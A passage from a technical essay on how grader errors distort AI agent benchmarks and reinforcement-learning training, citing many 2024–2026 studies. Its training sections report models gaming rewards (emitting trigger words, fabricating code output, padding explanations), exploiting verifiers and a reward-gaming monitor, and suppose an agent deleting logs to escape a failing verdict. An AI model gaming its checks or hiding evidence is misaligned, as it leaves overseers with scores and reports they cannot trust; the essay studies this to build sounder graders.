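So with this grader, the correction formula never beats the labels it depends on. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two responses is better. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, a judge was accurate enough for the correction to beat the labels.

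The formula's advantage over prediction-powered inference is that an evaluator may be able to reuse the error rates. If the labelled runs contain a different share of correct runs from the graded ones, prediction-powered inference becomes biased, but the formula doesn't, provided that TPR and TNR stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the formula this way to estimate how often two comments in scientific peer reviews make a similar point. A GPT-5.4 judge classified 65,704 pairs of comments, and its error rates came from only 164 labelled pairs. It correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. If similar pairs are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the three pairs that the judge wrongly called similar, since a judge with that error rate would call 3.2% of pairs similar even if none were.

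### How a ranking can reverse

If a grader has the same error rates for every agent, and TPR + TNR is greater than 1, better agents get higher expected scores. If the error rates differ between agents, the ranking can reverse. For example, a grader that makes no false acceptances can still rank agent A below a weaker agent B if A often solves tasks by unusual routes, which the grader wrongly rejects, and B uses the routes that the grader's author had in mind.

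| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 50% |
| Correct runs accepted | 70% | 95% |
| Reported success rate | 42% | 47.5% |

More runs would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Correcting both scores with one shared TPR doesn't help either. If the evaluator labels equal numbers of runs from each agent and pools them, the TPR is about 0.81. The corrected scores are 52% for A and 58% for B, so B's false lead grows from 5.5 points to almost 7.

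Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a real case of this. Two older models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and Mistral Large judged the answers. Gemma was actually more accurate, but the judge could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones (TPR + TNR − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen).

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Points | 95% interval |
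|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the comparison far worse. Only prediction-powered inference clearly put the right model ahead, and it exaggerated the lead. On mathematics questions, the judge's error rates for the two models did not differ significantly, yet the shared correction put Qwen 8.9 points ahead when the models were practically tied. Fiedler recommends publishing the true positive rate (TPR), the true negative rate (TNR) and TPR + TNR − 1 with confidence intervals, along with the difference in TPR + TNR − 1 between the models. If that difference is large, the evaluator should weaken the claim instead of picking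 whichever estimate looks best.

Large public leaderboards have enough grader error to affect their rankings. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. It first had to fix new tests for 53 tasks because they had become overspecified. With the strengthened tests, scores fell by an average of 14.56 points, and the rank correlation between the old and new leaderboards was 0.82.

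In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) used those results to examine the top 30 agents. The stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, with a range of 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. Neighbours on the leaderboard are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Correcting the verdicts reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had different scores, but removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. The original order of neighbours was therefore mostly noise, and the new order isn't much better. The correction did help at a coarser level by reducing the group statistically tied with the leader from 23 agents to five.

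### Combining checks

Suppose a grader has two checks, each of which accepts 95% of correct runs and 20% of incorrect ones. Their errors are independent, meaning that once we know whether a run is correct, one check's verdict doesn't help predict the other's.

If a run must pass both checks, the grader accepts 0.95² = 90% of correct runs and 0.20² = 4% of incorrect ones. If passing either check is enough, it accepts 1 − 0.05² = 99.75% of correct runs and 1 − 0.80² = 36% of incorrect ones. If the agent succeeds half the time, precision is 0.83 with one check, 0.96 when both must pass, and 0.73 when either is enough.

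If a grader requires a run to pass ten independent checks, and each check accepts 98% of correct runs, the grader accepts about 82% of correct runs (0.98¹⁰). If no correct run fails more than one check, it accepts 80%.

Correlated errors make two checks behave more like one. The next table gives the shares of correct and incorrect runs accepted, in that order.

| Correlation between the errors | Both must pass | Either is enough |
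|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90%, 4% | 99.75%, 36% |
| 0.5 | 93%, 12% | 97%, 28% |
| 1 | 95%, 20% | 95%, 20% |

Two model judges that both rely on the agent's own account of a run will often accept the same incorrect runs, so requiring both to pass adds less protection than it would if their errors were independent. Checks designed for different faults can do better than independent ones. If one check reliably catches duplicate requests and the other reliably catches changed settings, a run with either fault fails at least one check, even though each check alone misses many incorrect runs.

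### Retrying until a run passes

An agent can use a grader to choose its answer by attempting a task repeatedly and returning the first run that passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that attempt *k* is the first to pass and is also correct is (1 − *r*)^(*k* − 1) × *θ* × TPR. Adding this up over all possible attempts gives

*θ* × TPR / *r* = precision

Retrying cannot raise accuracy on a task above the grader's precision on that task. With the grader from the start of this section and a task that the agent solves 10% of the time, one attempt returns a correct run 8% of the time and an incorrect one 9% of the time. Ten attempts raise these figures to 40% and 45%, and unlimited attempts raise them to 47% and 53%.

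False rejections lower this ceiling if the grader also makes false acceptances. On the same task, halving the TPR to 0.40 would cut the ceiling from 47% to 31%. The agent would also need more attempts, because fewer runs would pass. If the grader makes no false acceptances, retrying can eventually find a correct run that passes at any positive TPR. But if a grader rejects every correct solution to a task, as many of the generated graders in VerifierBench did, any run that passes is wrong, however many times the agent retries.

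Across a set of tasks, the ceiling is the average of the precisions on the individual tasks, which can be much lower than the precision on first attempts. Suppose an agent solves each task in the easy half of a benchmark 90% of the time and each task in the hard half 10% of the time. The benchmark score is 45% and the precision is 0.89, the same as if every task had a 50% success rate. But the precision is 0.99 on the easy tasks and 0.47 on the hard ones, so the success rate with unlimited retries is only 73%.

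Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, seem to have been the first to state this limit for language models. They used the tests from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, to choose solutions, and a much larger set of tests to decide which were correct. Solutions that passed the HumanEval tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

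They also modelled the order in which successes and mistakes arrive. For Llama 3.1 8B, they assumed that 58% of tasks are easy and that the tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of wrong ones. A rejected first attempt then lowers the chance that the task is easy from 58% to 17%. Among solutions that pass on the first attempt, correct ones outnumber wrong ones by about five to one. The ratio falls to 1.4 to 1 on the second attempt, and on the third, wrong solutions outnumber correct ones. If the harm from a wrong solution equals the benefit of a correct one, the agent should stop after two attempts. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, when the harm was four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models. These models are old, but the same calculation applies to newer ones whenever their grader accepts wrong solutions.

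Later work has tried to improve selection with better graders. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, trained a model to find inputs on which candidate programs disagree, then chose the program whose outputs agreed most often with the others. With 64 candidates from a Qwen3 model, this raised accuracy on olympiad problems from 62.8% to 74.5%, compared with 70.2% using random inputs. More candidates did not help a weaker selector that simply scored each program. Its accuracy was 63.0% with eight candidates and 61.9% with 64.

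Those accuracy figures still depend on the benchmark's tests. Ma and colleagues found an input on which two programs that had passed all the official tests gave different answers, 159 and 167.

### Runs without a verdict

With a third verdict, UNKNOWN, a grader doesn't have to guess when evidence is missing. If a grader requires several properties, it can return FAIL as soon as it establishes one violation, PASS when it has confirmed every property, and UNKNOWN otherwise. In the dinner task, an agent that never billed Chloe fails even if the record of outgoing messages is missing. But if all three requests are right and the user had forbidden other messages, the grader must return UNKNOWN without that record. *AgentEval* (2026) follows this logic and also keeps crashed measurements separate from the agent's failures.

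Counting ungraded runs as failures can greatly distort an agent's score. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* examined a 13-point gap between a general-purpose agent and one built for an airline benchmark. The general-purpose agent often ended conversations in a way that never triggered the grader, so about half its runs had no score, and the leaderboard recorded them as failures. Grading those runs under the benchmark's own rule closed the gap.

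With UNKNOWN verdicts, an evaluator can report a range. If *P* of *N* runs pass and *U* are unknown, the success rate lies between

*P* / *N* and (*P* + *U*) / *N*

The lower bound counts every unknown run as a failure, and the upper bound counts them all as successes. In *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, Gao and Zhou calculated such bounds for five benchmarks by checking whether the stored records supported each benchmark's claim of success.

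| Benchmark | Original score | Bounds | Unknown | Contradicted verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% | 2 |
| AgentDojo | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% | 16.7% | 4 |
| τ³-bench, shop tasks | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% | 24 |
| AppWorld | 73.3% | 73.3% to 73.3% | 0% | 0 |
| MiniWoB | 40.0% | 39.3% to 39.3% | 0% | 2 |

AndroidWorld's range is wide mostly because the records don't include the phone's final state. Leaving out the unknown runs would give a single figure of about 32%, but that assumes they succeeded as often as the others. In τ³-bench, almost every run has a verdict, but the original score lies outside the bounds because the records contradict some of the verdicts behind it.

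These bounds describe a fixed set of runs and are not confidence intervals, so a claim about future runs must also allow for chance. They contain the true rate only if the PASS and FAIL verdicts are right by the standard that matters to the user. The bounds take the benchmark's definition of success as given, so AppWorld's range has zero width even though some of its tests accept a duplicate payment request.

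Letting a judge return "unresolved" can also change how two agents compare. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026), one web agent led another by 8.17 points when a judge predicted which runs had succeeded. On the same runs, the lead fell to 1.33 points when the judge had to support each success with evidence and could return "unresolved". The leading agent had fewer proven failures but more unresolved runs, so counting only supported successes doesn't settle which agent was better.

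When selecting among runs, the safest rule is to give no credit for missing evidence. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) ranks candidates from verified down to refuted and never passes an uncertain one. This protects precision but may leave an agent with no acceptable run to return.

### How strict the grader should be

Many graders can be made more or less strict, for example by changing the score a model judge must give for a run to pass. Suppose the same grader has three settings. The last two columns show its mistakes on 100 runs, 50 of which are correct.

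| Setting | TPR | FPR | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.30 | 2.5 | 15 |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.10 | 10 | 5 |
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.01 | 25 | 0.5 |

Suppose a false acceptance is *c* times as harmful as a false rejection. The lenient setting then does the least total harm when *c* is below 0.75, the strict setting when *c* is above 3.3, and the middle setting in between. When only 10% of runs are correct, the strict setting does the least harm whenever *c* is above 0.37, because there are many more incorrect runs to accept by mistake.

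**A leaderboard** has to tell agents apart, and both kinds of error make that harder. If the error rates are known and equal for all agents, the number of runs needed is proportional to *r*(1 − *r*) / (TPR + TNR − 1)². For agents that succeed about half the time, the middle setting needs 9% fewer runs than the lenient one and 36% fewer than the strict one. If the error rates differ between agents, grading them equally matters more than reducing the number of runs. A lenient setting that accepts 95% of both agents' correct runs may rank them better than a stricter one that tends to reject correct runs that take unusual routes.

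A release decision usually calls for a stricter grader. Suppose a company sends passing code changes straight to its customers, and shipping a bad change is 20 times as bad as holding back a good one. If a false rejection counts as 1 and a false acceptance as 20, the mistakes in 100 runs total 302.5 with the lenient setting, 110 with the middle one and 35 with the strict one.

The company could also use two settings together. If every run that passes the strict setting also passes the lenient one, the company can release the runs that pass both, reject those that fail both, and have a person review the 37 that pass only the lenient one. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, this leaves 0.5 false acceptances and 2.5 false rejections. At the same costs, the total is 12.5 plus the cost of the reviewer's time.

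**A filter on training data** can discard correct runs if new ones are easy to produce. From 10,000 runs with a 10% success rate, the lenient setting keeps 950 correct and 2,700 incorrect examples, while the strict one keeps 500 correct and 90 incorrect. Doubling the number of runs would give the strict filter 1,000 correct examples and 180 incorrect ones. But if the strict setting always rejects the same unusual solutions, extra runs make up for the number of lost examples without restoring their variety.

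## How grader errors act on training

Reinforcement learning can train an agent on a grader's verdicts. The agent attempts each task several times, the grader returns PASS or FAIL for each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour in the passing attempts more likely. The grader's mistakes therefore change the agent's behaviour as well as its score.

Most recent experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close relative, which compares each run with the other attempts at the same task. A run's *advantage* is

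*A* = (*r* − mean) / *s*

where *r* is its reward, usually 1 for PASS and 0 for FAIL, and the mean and standard deviation *s* come from the whole group. Runs with a positive advantage become more likely. If six of eight attempts pass, each passing run gets +0.58 and each failing run −1.73. If all eight get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that task.

### Why random errors slow learning

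In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive how random grader errors affect training. They assume every correct run passes with probability TPR and every incorrect run with probability FPR, whatever the agent did. Let *p* be the share of the agent's runs that are incorrect.

1. A correct run earns TPR on average and an incorrect one earns FPR. The difference is *J* = TPR − FPR, which is the same as TPR + TNR − 1.
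2. Subtracting the group's mean doesn't change this difference. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, turns it into *J*/σ.
3. Training shifts probability towards the runs with the higher advantage. With learning rate η, *p* changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)²

If the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, every factor except *J* is positive. The share of incorrect runs therefore falls when *J* is positive, stays the same when it is zero and rises when it is negative. A grader that accepts 80% of correct runs and 10% of incorrect ones has *J* = 0.7. When half the runs are correct, the agent learns about 70% as fast as it would from a perfect grader, but in the same direction.

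False acceptances and false rejections have different effects late in training. If the grader accepts every correct run, the remaining mistakes eventually shrink in proportion to 1/*t*², where *t* is training time. With any false rejections, they shrink only in proportion to 1/*t*, so halving them requires doubling the training time instead of multiplying it by 1.4. When nearly every run passes, a rare failure gets a large negative advantage, but random rejections of correct runs reduce the contrast between correct and failed runs.

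Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on Python tasks and found the predicted boundary at *J* = 0. However, the prediction that noise affects only the speed of learning applies to unlimited training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, gives this experiment's scores at *J* = 0.3 as 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for a clean grader. Slower learning can therefore produce a worse agent when the training budget is limited.

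Tolerance for noise also depends on the model. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's final mathematics score only from 75.85% to 72.02%, while a Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. One Qwen model gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test after training with random rewards, so some of the reported robustness may come from Qwen's earlier training.

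### Errors that an agent can learn to trigger

The derivation assumes that every incorrect run has the same chance of passing. Suppose that half of an agent's runs are correct, 5% do the task but send a duplicate request, and 45% fail in other ways. The grader passes every correct run and every run with a duplicate, and fails the rest. Its FPR is 0.05 / 0.50 = 10%, so *J* is 0.9, higher than for the noisy grader above. But a run with a duplicate gets the same reward as a correct one. Training removes the other failures, and then every remaining incorrect run contains a duplicate request. The FPR is now 100%, *J* is zero, and learning stops with the duplicates still there.

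Wrong behaviours that the grader rewards may take over during training. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several behaviours earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually replaces the rest. Valid variants can be lost the same way, so even an agent trained with a perfect grader may end up using only one of them.

A more sophisticated algorithm can't distinguish the accepted duplicates from the correct runs using the same verdicts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows this with a simulation in which two ways of labeling responses as correct or as exploits fit the grader's feedback equally well. The second labeling swaps the two groups, so an adjustment that suppresses exploits under the first labeling suppresses correct responses under the second.

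Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such systematic errors on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, which began with about 20% of answers right and reached about 90% with an accurate grader. Then they gave the grader one fault at a time:

- **Random errors.** At the levels tested, these mostly delayed learning.
- **Rejecting a common format.** The models stopped using the format and went on to learn the task.
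- **Accepting nearly right answers.** The models improved for a while and then stalled. By about step 50 almost every answer passed.
- **Accepting anything that contains "Certainly".** The models opened with the word, still did most of the arithmetic properly, and stalled below the normal level.
- **Accepting anything that contains "python".** The models wrote code that nobody ran and made up its output. Accuracy fell almost to zero.

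Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a clean grader, 64.3% with "Certainly" as the trigger, and 0.6% with "python". To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage* as the average advantage, under the true grader, of outputs that contain it. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Common phrases that tended to appear in bad answers caused collapse, while phrases that tended to appear in good answers caused a plateau, even some that were rare at first. Rare phrases from bad answers mostly disappeared.

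The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the final result was worse because the models learned to guess consistently high or low.

A harmful extra action makes the whole run incorrect, but the habit that produces it may appear mostly in good runs. An agent that resends every request after an error usually completes the task, so a reward based only on reaching the goal reinforces the habit, along with the occasional duplicate it causes.

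Real graders have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a model judge that gave high scores so easily to openings that sound like reasoning that 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Meta's researchers also saw an agent exploit the ARE verifier during training and added a check to stop it.

However, some permissive graders do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) compared training on ordinary programming tests, which let some wrong programs through, with training on stricter versions. It reported that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on separate problems differed by only 0.20 points. The accepted mistakes also didn't become more common over 800 steps, probably because each weak test missed a different mistake, so the model had no single trick to learn. A payment grader that ignores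 duplicates is more dangerous because it makes the same mistake on every task.

How permissive the grader is also matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with judges that score answers against a list of criteria, and checked the scores with a panel of stronger models. With a weak judge on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training, according to Gupta and Joshi. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

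### Optimistic graders and padded explanations

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate the true reward for every run. An automatic policy allows or blocks a tool call based on ten features, such as the user's role, the tool and the destination, which have 124,416 possible combinations. The model receives the policy and the decision and writes a short explanation.

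A good explanation cites the features that determined the decision and leaves out the rest. Arunkumar and colleagues call a set of features a minimal sufficient reason if fixing them guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and no smaller part of the set would do. The exact reward combines two quantities:

- Precision *P* is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason.
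- Recall *R* is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites, using whichever reason gives the highest value.

The reward is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall, minus penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. If three features determined the decision, citing exactly those three gives a reward of 1. Citing them along with five irrelevant ones gives *P* = 3/8 and *R* = 1, for a reward of 0.55.

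They then built seven degraded graders:

1. The outcome-only grader checks whether the explanation states the right decision and ignores the reasons.
2. The sufficiency grader checks how far the cited features guarantee the decision.
3. The recall-only grader drops precision.
4. The noisy grader randomly changes which features it thinks the explanation cited.
5. The coarse grader can't distinguish features within a group.
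6. The stale grader uses a policy with one rule missing.
7. The judge has a language model identify the cited features.

Each run trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps, starting from a true reward of 0.731. The exact grader scored everything in the background. Where a cell has two values, they come from two random seeds.

| Grader used in training | Final true reward | Features cited, early → late | Steps without a signal |
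|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 | 68, 51 |
| Recall-only | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 | 75 |
| Outcome-only | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 | 137 |
| Noisy, 5% per feature | 0.821 | 4.7 → 3.8 | 0 |
| Noisy, 15% per feature | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 | 0, 0 |
| Noisy, 30% per feature | 0.641 | 5.1 → 4.5 | 0 |
| Coarse | 0.844, 0.806 | 6.2 → 4.2, 4.0 → 5.4 | 9, 12 |
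| Stale | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 → 3.3, 4.1 → 4.5 | 16, 4 |
| Judge | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 | 26 |

Training with the sufficiency and recall-only graders led the model to pad its explanations with extra features. Citing another feature can never lower either score, so the model cited more and more. On held-out tasks, the recall-only score was 0.974 when the true reward was 0.692. The explanations didn't get longer, so a check on length would have missed the padding.

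The recall-only grader is much like a grader that checks only the required results, since both confirm that everything necessary is present and ignore whatever else the agent adds. Measuring precision penalizes unneeded additions, much as a frame condition rules out changes the task didn't call for.

The outcome-only grader failed differently. The model already stated the right decision almost every time, so all the runs in a group passed and 137 of the 150 steps had no effect. The model learned neither to pad nor to explain. Similarly, once an agent nearly always sends the three dinner requests, a goal-only reward doesn't train it to stop making unrequested changes.

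The stale and coarse graders often gave the wrong score, but they usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO depends mainly on that ranking. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured *selection error*, the chance that a grader ranks the worse of two explanations higher. It was 0.208 for the sufficiency grader and 0.030 for the coarse one. After adjusting for steps without a signal, graders that overestimated quality did 2.3 times as much damage per unit of selection error as graders that underestimated it.

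That comparison is per unit of error. In absolute terms, noise of 15% or 30% per feature did about as much damage as the sufficiency grader. Those noise levels are high, since even a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features corrupts about 80% of explanations.

The direction of the results replicated more reliably than their size. In all ten replications, which used different software, models and settings, the sufficiency grader did worse than the exact one, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The extra harm from optimistic graders was 3.2-fold in the replications (interval 1.0 to 10.5).

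The experiment was also narrow. The models were small, several graders had only one original run, and the extra content the models learned to add was an irrelevant reason in a paragraph of text. The models had no access to an account they could damage. The study is good evidence that models can learn to exploit a missing precision term during training, but it doesn't show how quickly an agent would learn to make harmful changes.

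### When false rejections do more damage

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*. They trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems, randomly flipped some verdicts, and concluded that false rejections hurt more than false acceptances.

Their own fitted curves give this little support. For the larger model, the curve predicts that 30% false acceptances alone would raise accuracy by 8.5 points over a perfect grader, and 30% false rejections alone by 7.8. For the smaller model, it predicts that false acceptances would do more harm, lowering accuracy by 6.1 points, compared with 2.1 for false rejections. Each combination of settings was run only once, and the predicted gains from wrong verdicts suggest that the curve is partly fitting noise. Rad and colleagues' experiment at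 *J* = 0.3 also found false acceptances slightly worse.

The two studies also tested different kinds of grader error. Mitsuhashi and colleagues flipped verdicts at random, so no wrong answer passed more often than another and the models had nothing to exploit. The sufficiency grader, by contrast, rewards padding every time. In both studies, grading good work too low slowed or damaged learning.

False rejections matter most when success is rare. Suppose an agent solves a task in 20% of attempts and tries it eight times, and the grader never accepts a wrong attempt. The chance that no attempt passes is 17% if the grader accepts every correct attempt, 25% if it accepts 80% of them, and 51% if it accepts 40%. When no attempt passes, the agent learns nothing from the group. *TinyV* (2025) uses a small model to recover correct mathematics answers that a rule-based grader has rejected. According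 to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of the rejected answers in its audit were correct, and recovering them raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

### Rewards for an agent that retries

Suppose the dinner agent sometimes gets an error after sending a request. If it then stops, it completes the task in 90% of runs and never duplicates a request. If it always resends, it completes the task in 95% of runs but sends one duplicate in 10% of runs. Assume all the duplicates occur in completed runs. If it instead checks the app first and resends only if the request is missing, it completes the task in 95% of runs without duplicates.

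| Reward | Stops | Resends | Checks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the three requests exist | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The same, minus 0.6 per duplicate | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 1 only if nothing else changed as well | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The goal-only reward favours resending over stopping and gives the agent no reason to check. An AppWorld-style test that accepts duplicate requests would do the same. With a penalty λ for each duplicate, resending earns 0.95 − 0.10λ, which is less than 0.90 when λ is above 0.5.

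The last row is a *gate*, which gives the reward only if the frame condition also holds. It rewards stopping more than resending and has no λ to choose. If some duplicates occurred in incomplete runs, resending would earn more than 0.85, but it could reach 0.90 only if every incomplete run contained a duplicate.

The right size for the penalty λ depends on the task. If stopping succeeded only half the time, λ would have to exceed 4.5 to make resending score worse than stopping, and the gate would score resending higher, 0.85 to 0.50. Rewarding resending may be acceptable for a payment request, but probably not for a bank transfer.

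The rewards also rank bad runs differently. Take a group of eight in which five runs are clean, one completes the task with a duplicate, and two are incomplete. These are the advantages:

| Reward | Clean | Duplicate | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Goal minus 0.6 per duplicate | +0.75 | −0.63 | −1.55 |
| Gate | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Gate, with −1 for a duplicate | +0.71 | −2.12 | −0.71 |

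The plain gate gives a duplicate and an unfinished task the same reward, so an agent that expects to fail loses no reward by trying something harmful. If the user would prefer an unfinished task to a harmful extra action, that action needs a reward below zero, as in the last row.

All this assumes that the frame condition is right. Suppose the agent can text Ben to ask whether he has paid in cash, which raises the share of correct runs from 90% to 97%. A gate that forbids all new messages gives no reward to runs in which the agent asks, so it learns not to ask. A flat penalty above 0.07 for every unlisted change also teaches it not to ask, but deterring duplicates takes a penalty above 0.5, so no single penalty can deter duplicates and still let the agent ask. The author has to allow messages to the diners or set different penalties for different changes.

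A false rejection does more harm during training than elsewhere, because the agent stops trying the valid route. When Egashira and colleagues' grader rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) trained a coding model partly on problems whose tests were unverified or rejected the official solution. The model stopped improving at a lower level, and the paper suggests that it had discarded correct algorithms. An agent that has learned not to ask Ben because of a grader's errors could still get a perfect score from that grader.

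### Side-effect penalties

Research on penalties for unrequested changes predates agents built on language models. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* in 2018. Their agent loses reward when its actions make it harder to reach states that it could otherwise have reached. Breaking a vase costs more than moving it, because the agent can put a moved vase back. Turner and colleagues' *attainable utility preservation* instead penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. In both cases the reward has the general form

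task reward − β × (distance from a baseline)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. These methods try to protect things that the designer didn't list, whereas a frame condition needs an author to say which changes are allowed.

The choice of baseline can create new problems:

| Baseline | Possible problem in the dinner task |
|---|---|
| The accounts at the start | Ana pays during the run. This counts as a change, so the agent could reduce the penalty by refunding her. |
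| The accounts if the agent had never acted | The three payment requests are themselves changes. The agent could earn the reward and then cancel them. |
| The result of doing nothing at the current step | Undoing the requests no longer helps, but neither does correcting a mistake, such as making the user's payments private again. |

Graders that compare snapshots from before and after a run use the starting state as the baseline. In a simulation, an evaluator can get the second baseline by running the same scripted events without the agent, so that Ana's payment appears in both runs. Listing the three requests as required changes removes the agent's reason to cancel them, provided the grader checks only after the agent has finished.

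Reversibility is also an imperfect guide to harm. For example, the agent might cancel a duplicate request only after Ben has seen it. The early experiments used small grid worlds, where an algorithm can estimate which states remain reachable, but nobody can list the reachable states of a person's email and bank accounts.

Work on language-model agents has mostly used simpler rules. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes a GRPO reward that discourages an agent from calling a risky tool before it has sufficiently explored ordinary ones. The reward penalises the choice of tool, whether or not the call changes anything. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) gives a reason to expect that some such pressure is needed. In its experiments, models trained only on whether their final mathematics answers were right made more tool calls than the paper's estimate of a reasonable maximum. Those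 extra calls were only wasteful, but the reward wouldn't have discouraged harmful ones either. Gupta and Joshi found audits of graders for agents, but no studies of how those graders' errors affect training.

### Gates, penalties and uncertain verdicts

GRPO only compares runs within a group. If all eight runs make the user's payments public, a penalty lowers every reward equally and cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the mean. The agent can still learn to complete the task, but not to leave the setting alone. A gate gives all eight runs zero, so the agent learns nothing from them. In both cases, training can only favour leaving the setting alone if some runs do so. Adding examples that avoid the change, or instructions that forbid it, could provide such runs.

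Penalties and gates also rely on detecting the extra actions. When a monitor flags a run for gaming the reward, the run can be penalised or left out of training. *Steering RL Training* compared the two and found that penalties reduced gaming more, whatever the monitor's accuracy. But with less accurate monitors, penalties also harmed coding performance more, presumably because they punished good runs instead of just discarding them. In some cases the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor. Penalties are therefore better suited to a check that is almost never wrong, such as a count of payment requests, than to a model judge's verdict that something looks suspicious.

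When the grader returns UNKNOWN, the trainer has to choose a reward. Suppose four of eight runs pass, two fail and two are unknown.

| Treatment of unknown runs | Advantage of PASS | Advantage of FAIL | Advantage of UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| Reward of 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Leave them out | +0.71 | −1.41 | None |

Rewarding runs graded UNKNOWN encourages the agent to produce unclear evidence. If these runs are left out of training, an agent that deletes its logs after a mistake would turn a FAIL into an UNKNOWN and avoid the negative advantage. A reward of zero is therefore safer when the agent can affect the evidence. If the run is UNKNOWN because of a server crash that the agent didn't cause, leaving it out is fairer, since a zero would discourage whatever the agent happened to be doing.

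The table also shows that one doubtful verdict affects the whole group, because it changes the mean and standard deviation for every other run. *SetGRPO* (2026) addresses this for answers scored against rubrics. It estimates how far the scores could be off and limits updates whose direction depends too much on that uncertainty. On ten benchmarks of open-ended tasks, it did better than the other training methods it was compared with.

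Occasional access to a reliable grader can help too. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty grader with an accurate one. Using the accurate grader every tenth step mostly turned a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. This is harmless when the trigger is a word like "Certainly". But a run with a duplicate payment request can't be correct, so the accurate grader would keep discouraging the request while the faulty one kept rewarding it in between.
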